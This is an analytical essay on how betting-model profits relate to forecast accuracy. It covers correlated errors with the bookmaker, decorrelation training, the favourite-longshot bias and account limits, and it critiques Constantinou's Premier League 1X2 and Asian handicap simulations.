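### Telling the causes apart

If a model loses money, the evaluator should first recalibrate it on earlier matches, then fit the pool and settle the bets at margin-free odds. The table shows the results to expect when only one problem is present.

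| Check | Margin too large | No information beyond the odds | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration slope over all matches | about 1 | often about 1 | clearly above or below 1 |
| Pool weight after recalibration | above 0 | about 0 | above 0 |
| Yield at margin-free odds | positive | about 0 | rises after recalibration |
| Yield at higher betting thresholds | tends to rise | stays near the random bettor's loss | may fall if the largest gaps are the worst errors |
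| What might help | better prices, fewer bets | new data | recalibration, smaller stakes |

Many models have more than one of these problems. An overconfident model may have a small positive weight in the pool after recalibration, but too little information to cover the margin. The evaluator can check this by rerunning the simulation with the pooled probabilities instead of the model's own. If the pooled probabilities produce hardly any value bets, the model offers little to bet on at those odds.

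## Why a less accurate model can make money

A bet's expected return depends on the true chance of winning and the odds. The bettor's estimate only determines whether the bettor places it. Suppose a match can end only in a home win or an away win, and the home team's true chance is 50%. The bookmaker puts that chance at 45% and the bettor puts it at 60%. The bettor's error is twice the bookmaker's, but the bettor is right to back the home team because its odds are too high. With no margin the odds are 2.22, and the expected return is 0.50 × 2.22 − 1, or 11%. A 5% margin shortens the odds to 2.12 and cuts the return to about 6%.

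At odds of 2.12, the bettor's model predicts a return of 27%, which overstates the profit. To make money, the model only has to be right that the chance of winning is higher than the odds imply. Here the true chance is a third of the way from the bookmaker's estimate to the bettor's, and the bet would break even at 15% of the way.

### The bettor's advantage over the bookmaker

A bookmaker has to offer odds on every outcome, so bettors can exploit an error in either direction. A bettor can skip most matches and choose a side in the rest. Wunderlich and Memmert use this asymmetry in *Are betting returns a useful measure of accuracy in (sports) forecasting?* (2020) to explain how a model can make a profit without being more accurate than the bookmaker's.

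Profit can't show which of two models is more accurate. Suppose the two forecasters in the example swap roles. The new bookmaker gives the home team a 60% chance and the away team 40%, and so offers odds of 2.50 on the away team before any margin. The new bettor gives the away team 55% and backs it. The away team wins half the time, so the bettor's expected return is 25%, or 19% if the bookmaker adds a 5% margin. Each forecaster would make money betting against the other, which Wunderlich and Memmert call the profitability paradox.

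Hubáček and Šír make a similar argument in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*. If the bookmaker charges no margin, a bet loses money on average only when the bookmaker's estimate lies between the true chance and the bettor's estimate. If all three numbers are random, their six possible orders are equally likely, and the bettor picks the right side in four of them.

This two-to-one advantage depends on the bookmaker setting prices at random. An outcome priced at 10% then has a true chance of 50% on average, and even a bettor with random estimates will usually back it. Real odds are much better calibrated. If outcomes priced at 10% win 10% of the time, a bettor with random estimates breaks even on average before the bookmaker's margin and loses money after it. Being able to choose bets helps only a bettor who can identify wrong prices more often than chance.

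### Why it matters whether the errors are correlated

In the first example, the bookmaker's estimate was too low and the bettor's was too high. An estimate of 40% instead of 60% would have had the same size of error and the same accuracy scores, but the bettor would have backed the away team at 1.82 and lost 9% on average, even without a margin.

Wunderlich and Memmert studied this with a simulation, described in *Sports forecasting* (Wunderlich, 2022), in which they set the size of the bettor's and the bookmaker's errors and the correlation between them. When the two were equally accurate, the bettor made a profit in almost every set-up. The profit fell as their errors became more correlated, and rose when both made larger errors, because the bookmaker's larger mistakes left more to win. Other things equal, a more accurate model earned the bettor more.

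A short calculation shows why. Write σ_m for the standard deviation of the market's errors, σ_s for that of the model's, and ρ for the correlation between them. If the errors average zero, follow a normal distribution and do not depend on the true chance, the true chance lies on average a fraction

λ = (σ_m² − ρσ_mσ_s) / (σ_m² + σ_s² − 2ρσ_mσ_s)

of the way from the market's estimate to the model's. This is positive whenever ρ is less than σ_m/σ_s. If the market's errors are typically 3 percentage points and the model's are 5, the model is useful as long as the correlation is below 0.6.

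A model made by adding random noise to the market's probabilities would have a correlation of exactly σ_m/σ_s, and λ would be zero. To make money, a less accurate model therefore has to do better than a noisy copy of the odds. Pitcan's Serie A model had a fitted weight of zero, so it apparently did no better than such a copy.

The table shows approximate expected returns for evenly matched teams when the bookmaker's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. The bookmaker charges no margin, and the bettor always backs the side that is the better bet by the model's estimate.

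| Standard deviation of the model's errors | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | +4.0% | +3.6% | +3.6% |
| 3 points | +3.4% | +2.4% | +1.5% |
| 5 points | +2.5% | +0.5% | −1.5% |

The least accurate model earns more when its errors are uncorrelated with the bookmaker's than a model as accurate as the bookmaker earns when the correlation is 0.8. Correlation has little effect on the profit of the model with 2-point errors, because that model is more accurate than the bookmaker. This agrees with Wunderlich and Memmert's simulation, in which profits consistently fell as correlation rose only when the model was no more accurate than the bookmaker.

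A margin of 5% removes most of these profits. For the model with 5-point errors and no correlation, where λ is 26%, betting on every outcome that the model rates above its implied probability gives an expected return of −1.6%. Betting only when the gap is at least about seven points raises the return to +1.2%, with bets on roughly one match in ten. A stricter threshold helps here because the bookmaker makes errors that the model doesn't share. It didn't help in the earlier example because the market was always right.

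Wunderlich concludes that a profitable model is easier to build than one that forecasts more accurately than the betting market. The simulation supports this, but it lets the researcher choose the correlation, which a real modeller can't do.

#### Earlier evidence from finance

Economists had already found that more accurate forecasts don't always make more money. According to Wunderlich's review, Leitch and Tanner (1991) found only a very weak relationship between the accuracy of interest-rate forecasts and their profitability. They argued that a forecast can be profitable even if it is no more accurate than a naive one. Boothe and Glassman (1987) likewise found that the most accurate exchange-rate models weren't always the most profitable.

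Ertimur and colleagues (2007), however, found that analysts who forecast company earnings more accurately also tended to make more profitable share recommendations. Both findings are compatible with Wunderlich and Memmert's simulation, in which accuracy contributes to profit but isn't the only factor.

### Training a model to disagree with the odds

If sharing the bookmaker's errors reduces profit, a modeller could try to train a model to avoid them. Hubáček and Šír call this decorrelation. They begin with a proof that assumes the bettor uses flat stakes, the bookmaker takes no margin, and both make estimates that are correct on average, whatever the true chance is.

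The best possible correlation between the two sets of errors is −1. For a true chance r, the market's estimate m and the model's estimate s then satisfy

m − r = a × (s − r)

where a is negative. The two estimates always lie on opposite sides of the true chance. Whenever s is above m, r is above m too, and the bet has a positive expected return. Changing s could leave the bet on the same side, which wouldn't affect the return, or move it to the other side, which would turn an expected profit into a loss. No other model can therefore earn more. Even a model that always stated the true chance would earn only the same amount.

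Such a model is much better informed than its accuracy suggests. Anyone who knows a can combine a perfectly decorrelated model with the odds to get a perfect forecast. In the opening example, the bookmaker was 5 points too low and the bettor 10 points too high, so a is −0.5. The true chance is then (m − a × s) / (1 − a), which is (0.45 + 0.30) / 1.5, or 50%.

#### The training objective

Most models of this kind learn by minimising their average squared error. Hubáček and Šír add a penalty for making errors in the same direction as the bookmaker:

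(s − r)² + γ × (s − r) × (m − r)

The number γ sets the strength of the penalty. Since nobody observes the true chance, they used a different version for real matches:

(s − y)² − γ × (s − m)²

Here y is 1 if the home team won and 0 if it lost. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second rewards predictions that differ from the market's.

Rewarding disagreement for its own sake sounds like a way to lose money, but the objective can do something more useful. Consider all the matches that look the same in the model's data. If ȳ is the share that the home team won and m̄ is the average market probability, the forecast that minimises the second objective is

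s = (ȳ − γ × m̄) / (1 − γ)

for any γ below 1. Suppose home teams won 52% of these matches, but the market gave them only 50% on average. In one match the market probability is 56%, because the visitors' best player is injured, which the model's data don't show. An ordinary model forecasts 52% and backs the visitors. With γ at 0.8, the forecast is 60% and the bettor backs the home team. If the market is 2 points too low here as well, the true chance is 58%, and only the second bet is on the right side.

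The 60% forecast is less accurate than the market's 56% would be if the market had no usual error, and it will often exaggerate. But it gives more weight to the market's repeated mistakes and less to gaps that exist only because the model lacks information. At γ = 1 the objective stops working because the squared terms in s cancel and training pushes forecasts to 0 or 1.

#### Results on NBA games

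Hubáček and Šír tested the method on 9,093 NBA games from the 2006 to 2014 seasons. For each season, they trained a neural network only on earlier seasons and used it to forecast games from basic player statistics. The odds from 2010 onwards were Pinnacle's closing odds, with a margin of about 2.5%. Earlier odds came from several bookmakers, with a margin of about 4.5%.

They compared flat stakes with stakes that maximise the Sharpe ratio, which is expected profit divided by its standard deviation. For the two bets in the earlier table of stakes, the Sharpe rule puts about three and a half times as much on the favourite as on the longshot. These are the results for the network that didn't use the odds as an input.

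| γ | Correct picks | Yield with flat stakes | Yield with Sharpe stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.6% | −5.12% | +0.38% |
| 0.2 | 67.5% | −3.31% | +1.05% |
| 0.4 | 67.2% | −1.73% | +1.74% |
| 0.6 | 66.2% | −0.61% | +1.32% |
| 0.8 | 64.9% | −0.39% | +1.10% |
| 1 | 61.3% | −2.59% | −1.92% |

The bookmakers' favourites won about 69% of the games, so the network was less accurate than the market at every setting. Moderate decorrelation made it even less accurate but improved its yield under both staking rules. A second network, which did use the odds, picked more winners but earned slightly less with Sharpe stakes at every setting up to 0.8. Its best yield was 1.49%.

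The proof covers flat stakes, but flat stakes lost money at every setting. A likely reason is the bookmaker's margin, which the proof leaves out. Switching from flat to Sharpe stakes improved the ordinary network's yield by 5.5 percentage points, and decorrelation added at most another 1.4. A bettor who weights favourites heavily may also be profiting partly from the favourite-longshot bias.

Hubáček and Šír describe the profits as statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.14 percentage points on the best result. That figure comes from ten training runs tested on the same games, so it measures random variation in training but not luck in the game results. With one even-money bet on each of the 9,093 games, luck alone would give a standard error of about one percentage point. The improvement from decorrelation is more convincing than the 1.74% profit because it appears under both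 staking rules and at several values of γ.

#### A simulation with known probabilities

Hubáček and Šír also simulated bets without a bookmaker's margin, varying the correlation between the bettor's and bookmaker's probabilities while holding accuracy steady. In one set of simulations, the bookmaker picked about 71.5% of winners and the bettor about 70%, with the bettor's share staying the same to within a tenth of a percentage point. The bettor's flat-stakes yield was 3.1% at a correlation of 0.85, 0.5% at 0.90 and −5.5% at 0.95.

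The comparison between correlations is useful, but the profits are too high because the simulated bookmaker's probabilities were too close to 50%. With mid-range settings, a team priced at 70% would have won about 72% of the time, so anyone could have made money by backing favourites.

#### When decorrelation fails

Decorrelation can reduce the profits of a model that is more accurate than the market. In the table of returns, the model with 2-point errors earned less at a correlation of 0.5 than at zero, but it would earn the most as the correlation approached 1. Hubáček and Šír advise measuring a model's accuracy first and using ordinary betting methods if it is more accurate than the market.

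The method also fails if the bookmaker's probabilities are systematically wrong and the model's are not. For example, if the bookmaker always rates home teams too low, an unbiased model already bets on the right side most of the time, and decorrelating its estimates will move some bets to the wrong side. If the model is more biased than the bookmaker, decorrelation will usually help, but a correlation of −1 is no longer certain to be best.

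Full Kelly stakes are another exception, because bankroll growth depends on the difference in log loss between the bettor's and the bookmaker's probabilities. Suppose both teams have a 50% chance, the bookmaker gives the home team 30% and the bettor gives it 70%. A flat bet on the home team at 3.33 has an expected return of 67%. But under Kelly's rule, the bettor stakes 57% of the bankroll, twice the correct amount. A win multiplies the bankroll by 2.33 and a loss multiplies it by 0.43, so one win and one loss leave the bettor where they started. With half the Kelly stake, the bankroll would grow by about 9% per bet.

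### Making money without forecasting the match

Some bettors look for prices that are wrong compared with other prices, or for types of bet that bookmakers tend to misprice. Neither strategy requires an opinion about the teams.

#### Backing favourites

The favourite-longshot bias is the best-known pattern of this kind. A bettor in Hegarty and Whelan's football data would need odds about 2% longer than average to break even on the strongest favourites, but about 20% longer on the biggest outsiders. Backing favourites therefore loses little on average, but it becomes profitable only with better prices or further information.

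Economists disagree about what causes the bias. A 2024 paper listed in Whelan's *Research on Economics of Sports Betting* shows how it can arise when bookmakers are averse to risk. Other possible causes include bettors who enjoy taking risks and the insiders in Shin's model.

The pattern also varies between sports. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* cites studies that found the opposite bias in baseball and ice hockey betting. Hubáček and Šír found no bias in their NBA data large enough to bet on. A rule that works in football should therefore be tested again before anyone uses it in another sport.

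#### Using one market to bet against another

A bettor can also use one market's prices as the forecast and bet in another. Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch (2010) compared football bookmakers with a betting exchange and found that the exchange's prices were more accurate forecasts. Betting with bookmakers when their odds were longer than the exchange's produced above-average returns and, in some cases, a profit.

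Kaunitz and colleagues used the average odds of many bookmakers in the same way. Using regression, they found that a home win's true chance was close to the inverse of its average odds, less 3.4 percentage points to remove the bookmakers' margin. For a home favourite at average odds of 1.43, the estimated chance was 66.7%. Their rule was to bet on such a team only at odds above 1.54. The expected return at 1.54 is 2.8%.

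They suggest that bookmakers sometimes offer such odds to attract customers, or to balance their books after too many people have bet on the other side. Whichever explanation applies to a particular match, the strategy requires only that the average be a better estimate than the price that stands out.

Odds that differ from other bookmakers' still seem to contain some information. In the ten-year simulation, the average odds implied that the selected bets would win 45.9% of the time, but they won 44.4%. Over 56,435 bets, luck would typically account for a difference of only about 0.2 percentage points, though Kaunitz and colleagues call the match close. Bookmakers with unusually long odds may sometimes have known something that the others didn't. If the bets had won as often as predicted, the yield would have been about 7% instead of 3.5%.

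#### Account limits

Bookmakers ended Kaunitz and colleagues' real-money betting by limiting their bets to far less than their usual $50 stake. William Hill limited one bet to about $24, Interwetten to $11.11, Betway to $10.45 and Sportingbet to $1.25. Some bookmakers also inspected bets by hand before accepting them. At a yield of 7.2%, a $50 bet earns $3.60 on average and a $1.25 bet earns nine cents.

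Bookmakers have no reason to restrict bets at random, so the bets they still accept may be less profitable for the bettor than the ones they refuse. If so, a simulation that includes every bet at the full stake would overstate the yield (profit per unit staked) as well as the total profit.

Grant, Oikonomidis and colleagues found that some football bookmakers rarely change their odds but actively restrict informed customers, while others adjust their odds constantly and restrict few customers. They identified 545 sets of bets that would have guaranteed a profit by combining different bookmakers' odds. About half required a bet on the favourite at one of the restrictive bookmakers. One reason long odds and account limits often go together is that the odds most likely to be out of date are often at the bookmakers least willing to take bets from winning customers.

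#### Prediction markets in 2026

Prediction markets let customers trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* analyzed 23 million trades made on the American exchange Kalshi between March and May 2026. It found that prices for basketball, baseball and ice hockey games were well calibrated for most of each game. In the last ten minutes of trading, however, ice hockey teams priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never won.

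The study doesn't show that buying the losing teams' opponents would be profitable, because it doesn't test a betting strategy and its prices exclude fees. It also groups trades by the time left until the market closed at the end of the game, and traders couldn't know in advance when that would be. If a losing hockey team ties the score in the final minutes and the game goes to overtime, trades made before the comeback may fall outside the last ten minutes. This would remove some successful comebacks from the group and make losing teams look overpriced even if the prices were fair.

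The study also found that parlays, which pay only if several separate bets all win, cost more than the product of the individual prices when the bets were on different games. The excess grew with the number of bets, and it appeared even when the individual prices were well calibrated. This is a good reason not to buy parlays, but profiting from it would mean selling them at those prices and paying any fees.

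### What a profit reveals about pricing errors

To keep making a profit over many new bets, a bettor must choose outcomes that win more often than the odds imply. This requires information about errors in the odds, but it doesn't require accurate probabilities for those outcomes or for the matches the bettor skips.

In the opening example, the bettor's 60% forecast adds 0.01 to the expected squared error of a perfect forecast, while the bookmaker's 45% adds only 0.0025. If the bettor backs many such teams and finds that they win half the time, raising the market's probability to 50% for those teams removes the extra 0.0025. The model's choice of bets therefore makes it possible to forecast more accurately than the market, even though the model itself is less accurate.

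A logarithmic pool combines the model's probabilities with those implied by the odds, and the model's weight in the pool measures whether it adds information to the odds. A model with a high log loss can still have a positive weight if its disagreements with the odds tend to be in the direction of the true chance. The model's log loss alone would not show this. If the weight is zero, a repeatable profit from betting on those disagreements is hard to explain.

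The result of this test depends on which odds the evaluator uses. Kaunitz and colleagues based their forecast on the average odds, so it would have shown no advantage over them. It had an advantage only over the individual bookmaker whose price they took. An evaluator who scored it against the average would find no new information and might dismiss the profit as luck. Anyone who saw only the profit might conclude that they had a better football model than the bookmakers. For a simulation at maximum odds, the evaluator should therefore fit the pool twice, once with the average odds and once with the odds at which the bets were placed. If the model has weight only in the second fit, the profit comes from finding good prices and will probably disappear if the bettor can use only one bookmaker.

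## One model tested against both 1X2 and Asian handicap odds

A model may make a profit because its forecasts are accurate or because the odds in one market are generous. Betting on the same forecasts in a second market helps to separate these explanations. Constantinou did this for the English Premier League, simulating 1X2 and Asian handicap bets at both average and maximum odds over the 13 seasons from 2006/07 to 2018/19.

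### From past scores to forecasts

The model gives each team a home rating and an away rating, both measured in goals. The expected goal difference is the home team's home rating minus the visitors' away rating. After each match, the home rating moves slightly towards the result:

new rating = old rating + 0.018 × (actual goal difference − expected goal difference)

Suppose a home team rated 0.6 wins 3–0 against visitors rated −0.2. The model predicted a win by 0.8 goals, so the error is 2.2 goals and the home rating rises by about 0.04. The team's away rating rises by 70% of that amount, and the visitors' ratings fall correspondingly. Adjustments are three times as large for teams with little history. An earlier version of the ratings gave less weight to each extra goal in a big win. Constantinou dropped this feature because handicap bets depend on the full goal difference.

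The difference in ratings then goes into a Bayesian network, which is a set of linked probability distributions. The network sorts matches into 23 levels, from strong home favourites to strong away favourites. For each level, it uses other matches to estimate how long each team has the ball, how many shots it takes in that time, how many are on target and how many of those go in. These estimates give a distribution of goals for each team, from which the probabilities for both markets are calculated. At the top level the home team wins by 2.18 goals on average, and at the bottom it loses by 1.38.

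Although the network learns from possession and shots, its only input for a new match is the difference in ratings, which comes entirely from past scores. Matches at the same level of rating difference therefore get practically the same forecast. In 2010/11 the model gave a 41% chance of a home win, 27% of a draw and 32% of an away win when Bolton, Stoke and Sunderland hosted Blackpool, and when West Brom played Wigan. The average odds on the away team in these matches ranged from 5.13 to 5.82, implying chances of 17% to 19%.

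### Accuracy in the two markets

The model's 1X2 forecasts had an average RPS of 0.195. Season scores ranged from 0.184 at best to 0.213 at worst, a range only a little wider than chance would produce. Pitcan's Serie A scores had a 95% interval of about ±0.005 over seven seasons, or about ±0.013 for one season. Only one of Constantinou's 13 seasons is further than that from the average.

Constantinou compares the model's score of 0.195 with scores from earlier models, including 0.203 on Premier League matches, but gives no score for the bookmakers' odds on the same 13 seasons. The accuracy figures therefore don't show whether the model was better or worse than the market.

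The study also reports that the new ratings predict goal differences much better than two earlier versions, probably because of an arithmetic mistake. The new ratings missed the actual goal difference by an average of 1.23 goals. Constantinou squares this to get 1.51 and compares it with the earlier versions' mean squared errors of 2.63 and 2.66. But squaring the average error doesn't give the mean squared error. For example, errors of 0 and 2 goals average 1, which squares to 1, but their mean squared error is 2. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an average miss of 1.23 goals corresponds to a mean squared error of about 2.4, and most of the improvement disappears.

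#### A handicap score worse than 50–50

For handicap forecasts, Constantinou uses the two-outcome Brier score, which runs from 0 to 1. Someone who gives both sides 50% in every match scores 0.25. The model averaged 0.248 over the 13 seasons, but the data changed during that period. In the first five seasons, many of the recorded lines were not the ones that brought the two sides closest to even. Most of the lines for 2009/10 seem to be level handicaps, with average odds of 2.08 on home teams and 3.01 on away teams. Such lopsided bets are easier to predict, and the model scored 0.199 that season.

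Over the last eight seasons, when the lines were properly balanced, the model's Brier score averaged 0.257. The model did better than 0.25 in only one of those seasons, 2013/14, when it scored 0.249.

Constantinou doesn't say how refunded bets enter the score. If they are left out, the 50–50 forecast still scores 0.25. If they count as half a win, the 50–50 forecast scores better than 0.25, because it matches those results exactly. If they count as a loss for one side, the 50–50 forecast again scores 0.25, but the model's score would be unfairly high, since its probabilities assume no refund.

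A score above 0.25 doesn't rule out a profit. When the market probability is close to 50%, such a score means that the true chance lies, on average, less than halfway from 50% to the model's forecast, with larger disagreements counting for more. But a bet can break even well short of halfway. If the market probability is 50%, the implied probability is 51.5% and the model's forecast is 60%, the bet breaks even when the true chance is 51.5%, only 15% of the way from the market's estimate to the model's. The handicap forecasts could therefore be less accurate than always forecasting 50% and still pick some good bets, although their probabilities would be far too extreme.

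### Profit at each threshold

Constantinou staked one unit on each bet. The table gives the yield over all 13 seasons at several betting thresholds, in percentage points, with the number of bets in brackets.

| Threshold | 1X2, average odds | 1X2, maximum odds | Handicap, average odds | Handicap, maximum odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | −9.0% (4,334) | −1.2% (4,938) | −3.9% (3,914) | +0.1% (4,703) |
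| 5 points | −2.8% (1,699) | +2.6% (2,553) | −3.0% (1,932) | −1.6% (2,586) |
| 8 points | +5.5% (814) | +7.4% (1,345) | −0.9% (1,135) | +0.8% (1,587) |
| 9 points | +2.4% (612) | +16.9% (1,049) | +0.3% (936) | +1.4% (1,307) |
| 10 points | +2.3% (452) | +12.4% (807) | −0.8% (765) | +2.9% (1,080) |
| 12 points | −1.7% (241) | +13.5% (451) | −1.5% (488) | +0.0% (728) |
| 15 points | +11.5% (103) | +17.4% (184) | +2.0% (250) | +2.1% (369) |

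With no minimum gap, the model did about as badly as random betting, losing 9.0% on 1X2 bets at average odds. In Hegarty and Whelan's data, bets with an estimated 26% chance of winning lost 9.4% and those with a 48% chance lost 6.1%, so a 9.0% loss is typical of bets on moderate outsiders. Yields generally rose with the minimum gap, as they should if the model's disagreements with the bookmakers contain some information, but the rise was uneven.

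The jump from 7.4% to 16.9% on 1X2 bets at maximum odds is suspicious. Every bet that passes a nine-point threshold also passes an eight-point threshold, so subtracting one row from the other isolates the bets with a gap of eight to nine points. Those 296 bets lost 26%, while the 242 bets with a gap of nine to ten points made a profit of 32%. A model's forecasts are very unlikely to improve that much when the gap grows by one point, so luck must account for much of the difference.

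Constantinou argues that minor changes to the model would affect results only at thresholds of one or two points, but the table suggests they could affect results at other thresholds too. Raising every forecast by one point would select the same bets as lowering the threshold by one point, and in this part of the table a one-point change in the threshold changes the yield by more than nine percentage points.

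#### The best threshold in each season

Constantinou also found the threshold with the highest yield in each season, among thresholds with at least 30 bets. These are the 1X2 results at average odds for six of the seasons, in order of accuracy.

| Season | RPS | Best threshold | Bets | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007/08 | 0.184 | 7 points | 63 | −7.2% |
| 2009/10 | 0.188 | 2 points | 242 | −17.4% |
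| 2018/19 | 0.191 | 13 points | 32 | +19.6% |
| 2014/15 | 0.199 | 7 points | 73 | +39.2% |
| 2010/11 | 0.202 | 10 points | 33 | +46.0% |
| 2015/16 | 0.213 | 10 points | 65 | +14.9% |

The model's two most accurate seasons were the only two in which no threshold made money at average odds. A likely reason is that almost any model gets a better RPS when favourites win, while many of this model's 1X2 bets were on outsiders. Similarly, for handicap bets, the 2009/10 season had by far the best Brier score, but even its best threshold lost 4.6% at average odds, the worst result of the 13 seasons.

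The best threshold for handicap bets at average odds ranged from 2 to 15 points, depending on the season. Choosing each season's best threshold with hindsight gave an overall yield of 5.7%, whereas a fixed 10-point threshold lost 0.8%.

Choosing by yield can also be expensive in a bad season. In 2009/10 the two-point threshold had a slightly better yield than the ten-point threshold (−17.4% against −17.8%), but it lost 42 units on 242 bets, while the ten-point threshold lost 7 units on 41 bets. Partly for this reason, choosing each season's threshold by total profit gave a higher overall 1X2 yield at average odds in Constantinou's results (13.0%) than choosing it by yield (9.0%).

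#### One team's part in the best season

Constantinou lists all 33 of the 1X2 bets that produced the 46% yield in 2010/11. Eight were on Blackpool, who were playing their first Premier League season. Those eight made 10.5 of the season's 15.2 units of profit.

The ratings had no results for Blackpool, so they started the team at a neutral value. On the opening day, the model gave Blackpool a 41% chance of winning at Wigan and gave Wigan a 33% chance. The average odds on Blackpool were 4.50, which implied a 22% chance. Blackpool won 4–0, and later won at Stoke and Sunderland at odds above 5. They were relegated at the end of the season, so the bookmakers had been right to think them weak.

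In the handicap listing for the same season, 14 of the 43 bets were on Blackpool, and they made 4.6 of the 8.75 units of profit. Constantinou acknowledges that the ratings don't handle promoted teams properly. In 2010/11, the bets that resulted from this weakness happened to be profitable in both markets.

### Whether the handicap bets were on favourites

Constantinou reports that the model mostly backed outsiders in the 1X2 market but favourites in the handicap market, at average odds of 1.6 to 1.8. The paper does not explain this difference. A recount of the 2010/11 handicap listing shows that the difference comes from how the study counts wins.

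The summary table for that season reports 28 winning bets out of 43, at odds of 1.8. The listing contains only 21 full wins and two half wins. The study counts every bet that returned any money as a win, so the 28 also include three refunds and two half losses. It then calculates the odds by dividing the total returns of 51.75 units by 28, which gives 1.85.

The quoted odds on the 43 bets averaged about 2.1, and 30 of the bets were on the side with the longer odds. A few level-handicap bets at very long odds, including Blackpool at 4.23 against Newcastle, raised the average, but most of the others had odds close to 2.

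The same method would make random bets look like bets on favourites. In Hegarty and Whelan's sample, a random bet on a whole-goal line won in full about 36% of the time and was refunded 28% of the time. Constantinou's method would count both as wins, giving a win rate of 64%, or about 61% across all types of line. Random bets returned 96.4% of the stakes, so the method would calculate their average odds as 0.964 divided by 0.61, or about 1.59, although the real average was 1.92. Constantinou reported similar figures for handicap bets with no minimum gap, with a win rate of 59.5% and odds of 1.62.

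The profits and yields are unaffected because the listing settles each bet correctly. But the study reports that profits varied between seasons even though handicap bets commonly won more than 60% of the time, and attributes this to differences in the odds. A simpler explanation is that many of the bets counted as wins were refunds or half losses.

### Average and maximum odds

At their best fixed thresholds, the 1X2 bets made 44.7 units at average odds and 177.2 units at maximum odds, which Constantinou describes as an increase of 296%. Better odds raise the payout on each winning bet and allow more bets to pass the threshold, so the two simulations contain different sets of bets.

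For handicap bets, season averages give a rough idea of what random betting would have earned at each set of prices. In 2018/19, the average odds had a season mean of 1.96 on home teams and 1.94 on away teams. The inverses of these means add up to 102.6%, a margin of 2.6%. The maximum odds had means of 2.03 and 2.00, whose inverses add up to 99.3%, a margin of −0.7%. Over the last eight seasons, the margin calculated this way from maximum odds stayed between −0.7% and +0.5%.

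Random handicap bets at maximum odds would therefore have nearly broken even. The calculation is approximate because the inverse of the average odds is slightly lower than the average of the inverse odds. It also can't be used for the first five seasons, when many lines were lopsided.

The model's handicap results look modest against this baseline. At maximum odds, it lost money at every threshold from one to seven points, even though the seven-point threshold still included 1,883 bets. The ten-point threshold returned a profit of 2.9%, about three points better than random betting. At average odds, the same threshold lost 0.8%, about two points better than random betting. The change from a loss to a profit comes mainly from the better odds. The model itself improved returns by two or three points, if at all.

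Average odds are useful even though serious bettors look for the best price. Constantinou notes that many countries block access to some of the bookmakers and exchanges that offer the best odds. Hegarty and Whelan also avoid maximum odds because some are promotional prices, which are a poor guide to the teams' chances.

According to Hegarty and Whelan, most 1X2 betting is with traditional bookmakers, which charge high margins and restrict customers who win. Most handicap betting is with low-margin bookmakers such as Pinnacle, which accept large bets from professionals and use them to adjust their odds. A simulated yield of 3% on handicaps could therefore be worth more than a yield of 17% on 1X2 bets if the handicap bettor can stake thousands of pounds and the 1X2 bettor only a few.

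*Returns on complex bets* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2024) cites reports suggesting that Starlizard, a British firm that bets on football for wealthy clients, aims for profits of 1% to 3% on its bets. A model that uses only past scores is unlikely to earn several times as much for long.

### Training on the test seasons

Constantinou built the model using data that included the 13 test seasons, and chose the learning rates of 0.018 and 70% to minimise the error on 9,073 matches from 1992/93 to 2018/19. The network forecast each match using all the other matches in its data, including later ones.

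The learning rates are the smaller problem. Constantinou found 31 other combinations of rates with errors within 0.01% of the minimum, so rates chosen on earlier seasons would probably have given almost the same ratings.

The paper further supports Constantinou's defence that the network's relationships are stable. As the training data grew by one season at a time, the expected goal difference at each level barely changed, although possession and shots on target changed somewhat. An earlier model built in the same way came second in an international forecasting competition, with an RPS of 0.208 on new matches, compared with 0.211 in validation.

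The average RPS was 0.191 in the three seasons before the network's training data begin, compared with 0.197 in the other ten. This comparison is somewhat doubtful because one table in the paper lists 342 training matches for 2008/09, a season that was not used according to the text. But the table's season labels may simply be a year early.

Constantinou's main reason for not training on earlier seasons alone is that some of the 23 levels would have had too few matches. But the paper also says that five seasons are enough. Constantinou could have trained the network on 2009/10 to 2013/14, set the threshold in the same way, and then forecast the last five seasons without using any later matches. A profit in that test would have been much better evidence, even with fewer bets.

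### How the two markets differ

Hegarty and Whelan compared the odds in the two markets on the same 84,230 matches, without using a forecasting model.

| | 1X2 | Asian handicap |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss expected from the odds | 6.5% | 3.6% |
| Actual loss from equal stakes on every outcome | 7.8% | 3.6% |
| Loss on bets with about a 26% chance of winning in full | 9.4% | 3.5% |
| Loss on bets with about a 48% chance of winning in full | 6.1% | 4.1% |

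Handicap bets cover a narrower range of probabilities than 1X2 bets, which could hide a favourite-longshot bias. This isn't the main reason the two markets differ, because the difference remains in the last two rows, which compare bets with similar chances. In those rows, bets on outsiders lost over 50% more than bets on favourites in the 1X2 market but slightly less in the handicap market.

The 1X2 bias remained after Hegarty and Whelan allowed for differences between leagues and seasons. Bets on home and away teams with similar chances did about equally well, so the bias didn't come from mistakes about home advantage. Bets on draws lost about 2.5 percentage points less than bets on home wins with similar chances. In the handicap market, bets on the stronger team lost 4.2% and bets on the weaker team lost 3.3%.

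An evaluator checking for this bias in other data should use probabilities with the margin removed. *Comparing Two Methods for Testing the Efficiency of Sports Betting Markets* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2024) reports that regressions on the plain inverse odds were biased against finding it. The margin helps to explain why. In an unbiased market with a 6% margin, a 53% implied probability corresponds to a true chance of 50%, so the regression slope is about 0.94 instead of 1. A favourite-longshot bias raises the slope and can bring it back to about 1, which makes the odds look unbiased.

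#### Turning handicap odds into forecasts

To get probabilities from handicap odds, Hegarty and Whelan assumed that refunds occur at the average rate for each type of line. On whole-goal lines, refunds occurred in 28.3% of matches. With r as the chance of a refund, the chance that the favourite wins the bet is

P = (1 − r) × underdog's odds / (favourite's odds + underdog's odds)

For Arsenal v Crystal Palace at −1, with odds of 1.87 and 1.99, this gives Arsenal a 37.0% chance of winning by two or more goals, a 28.3% chance of winning by exactly one, and a 34.7% chance of not winning.

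On quarter-goal lines, write h for the chance of a half win for one side and a half loss for the other. The chance of a full win for the side that would half lose is the formula above with 1 − h/2 in place of 1 − r. The expected payout per unit staked is

h/2 + (1 − h/2) × O₁ × O₂ / (O₁ + O₂)

where O₁ and O₂ are the two odds. The formula printed in Hegarty and Whelan's 2023 working paper has 1 − h in the second term. This is a misprint, since at ordinary odds it would give an expected loss of about 17%. *Returns on complex bets* has the correct version.

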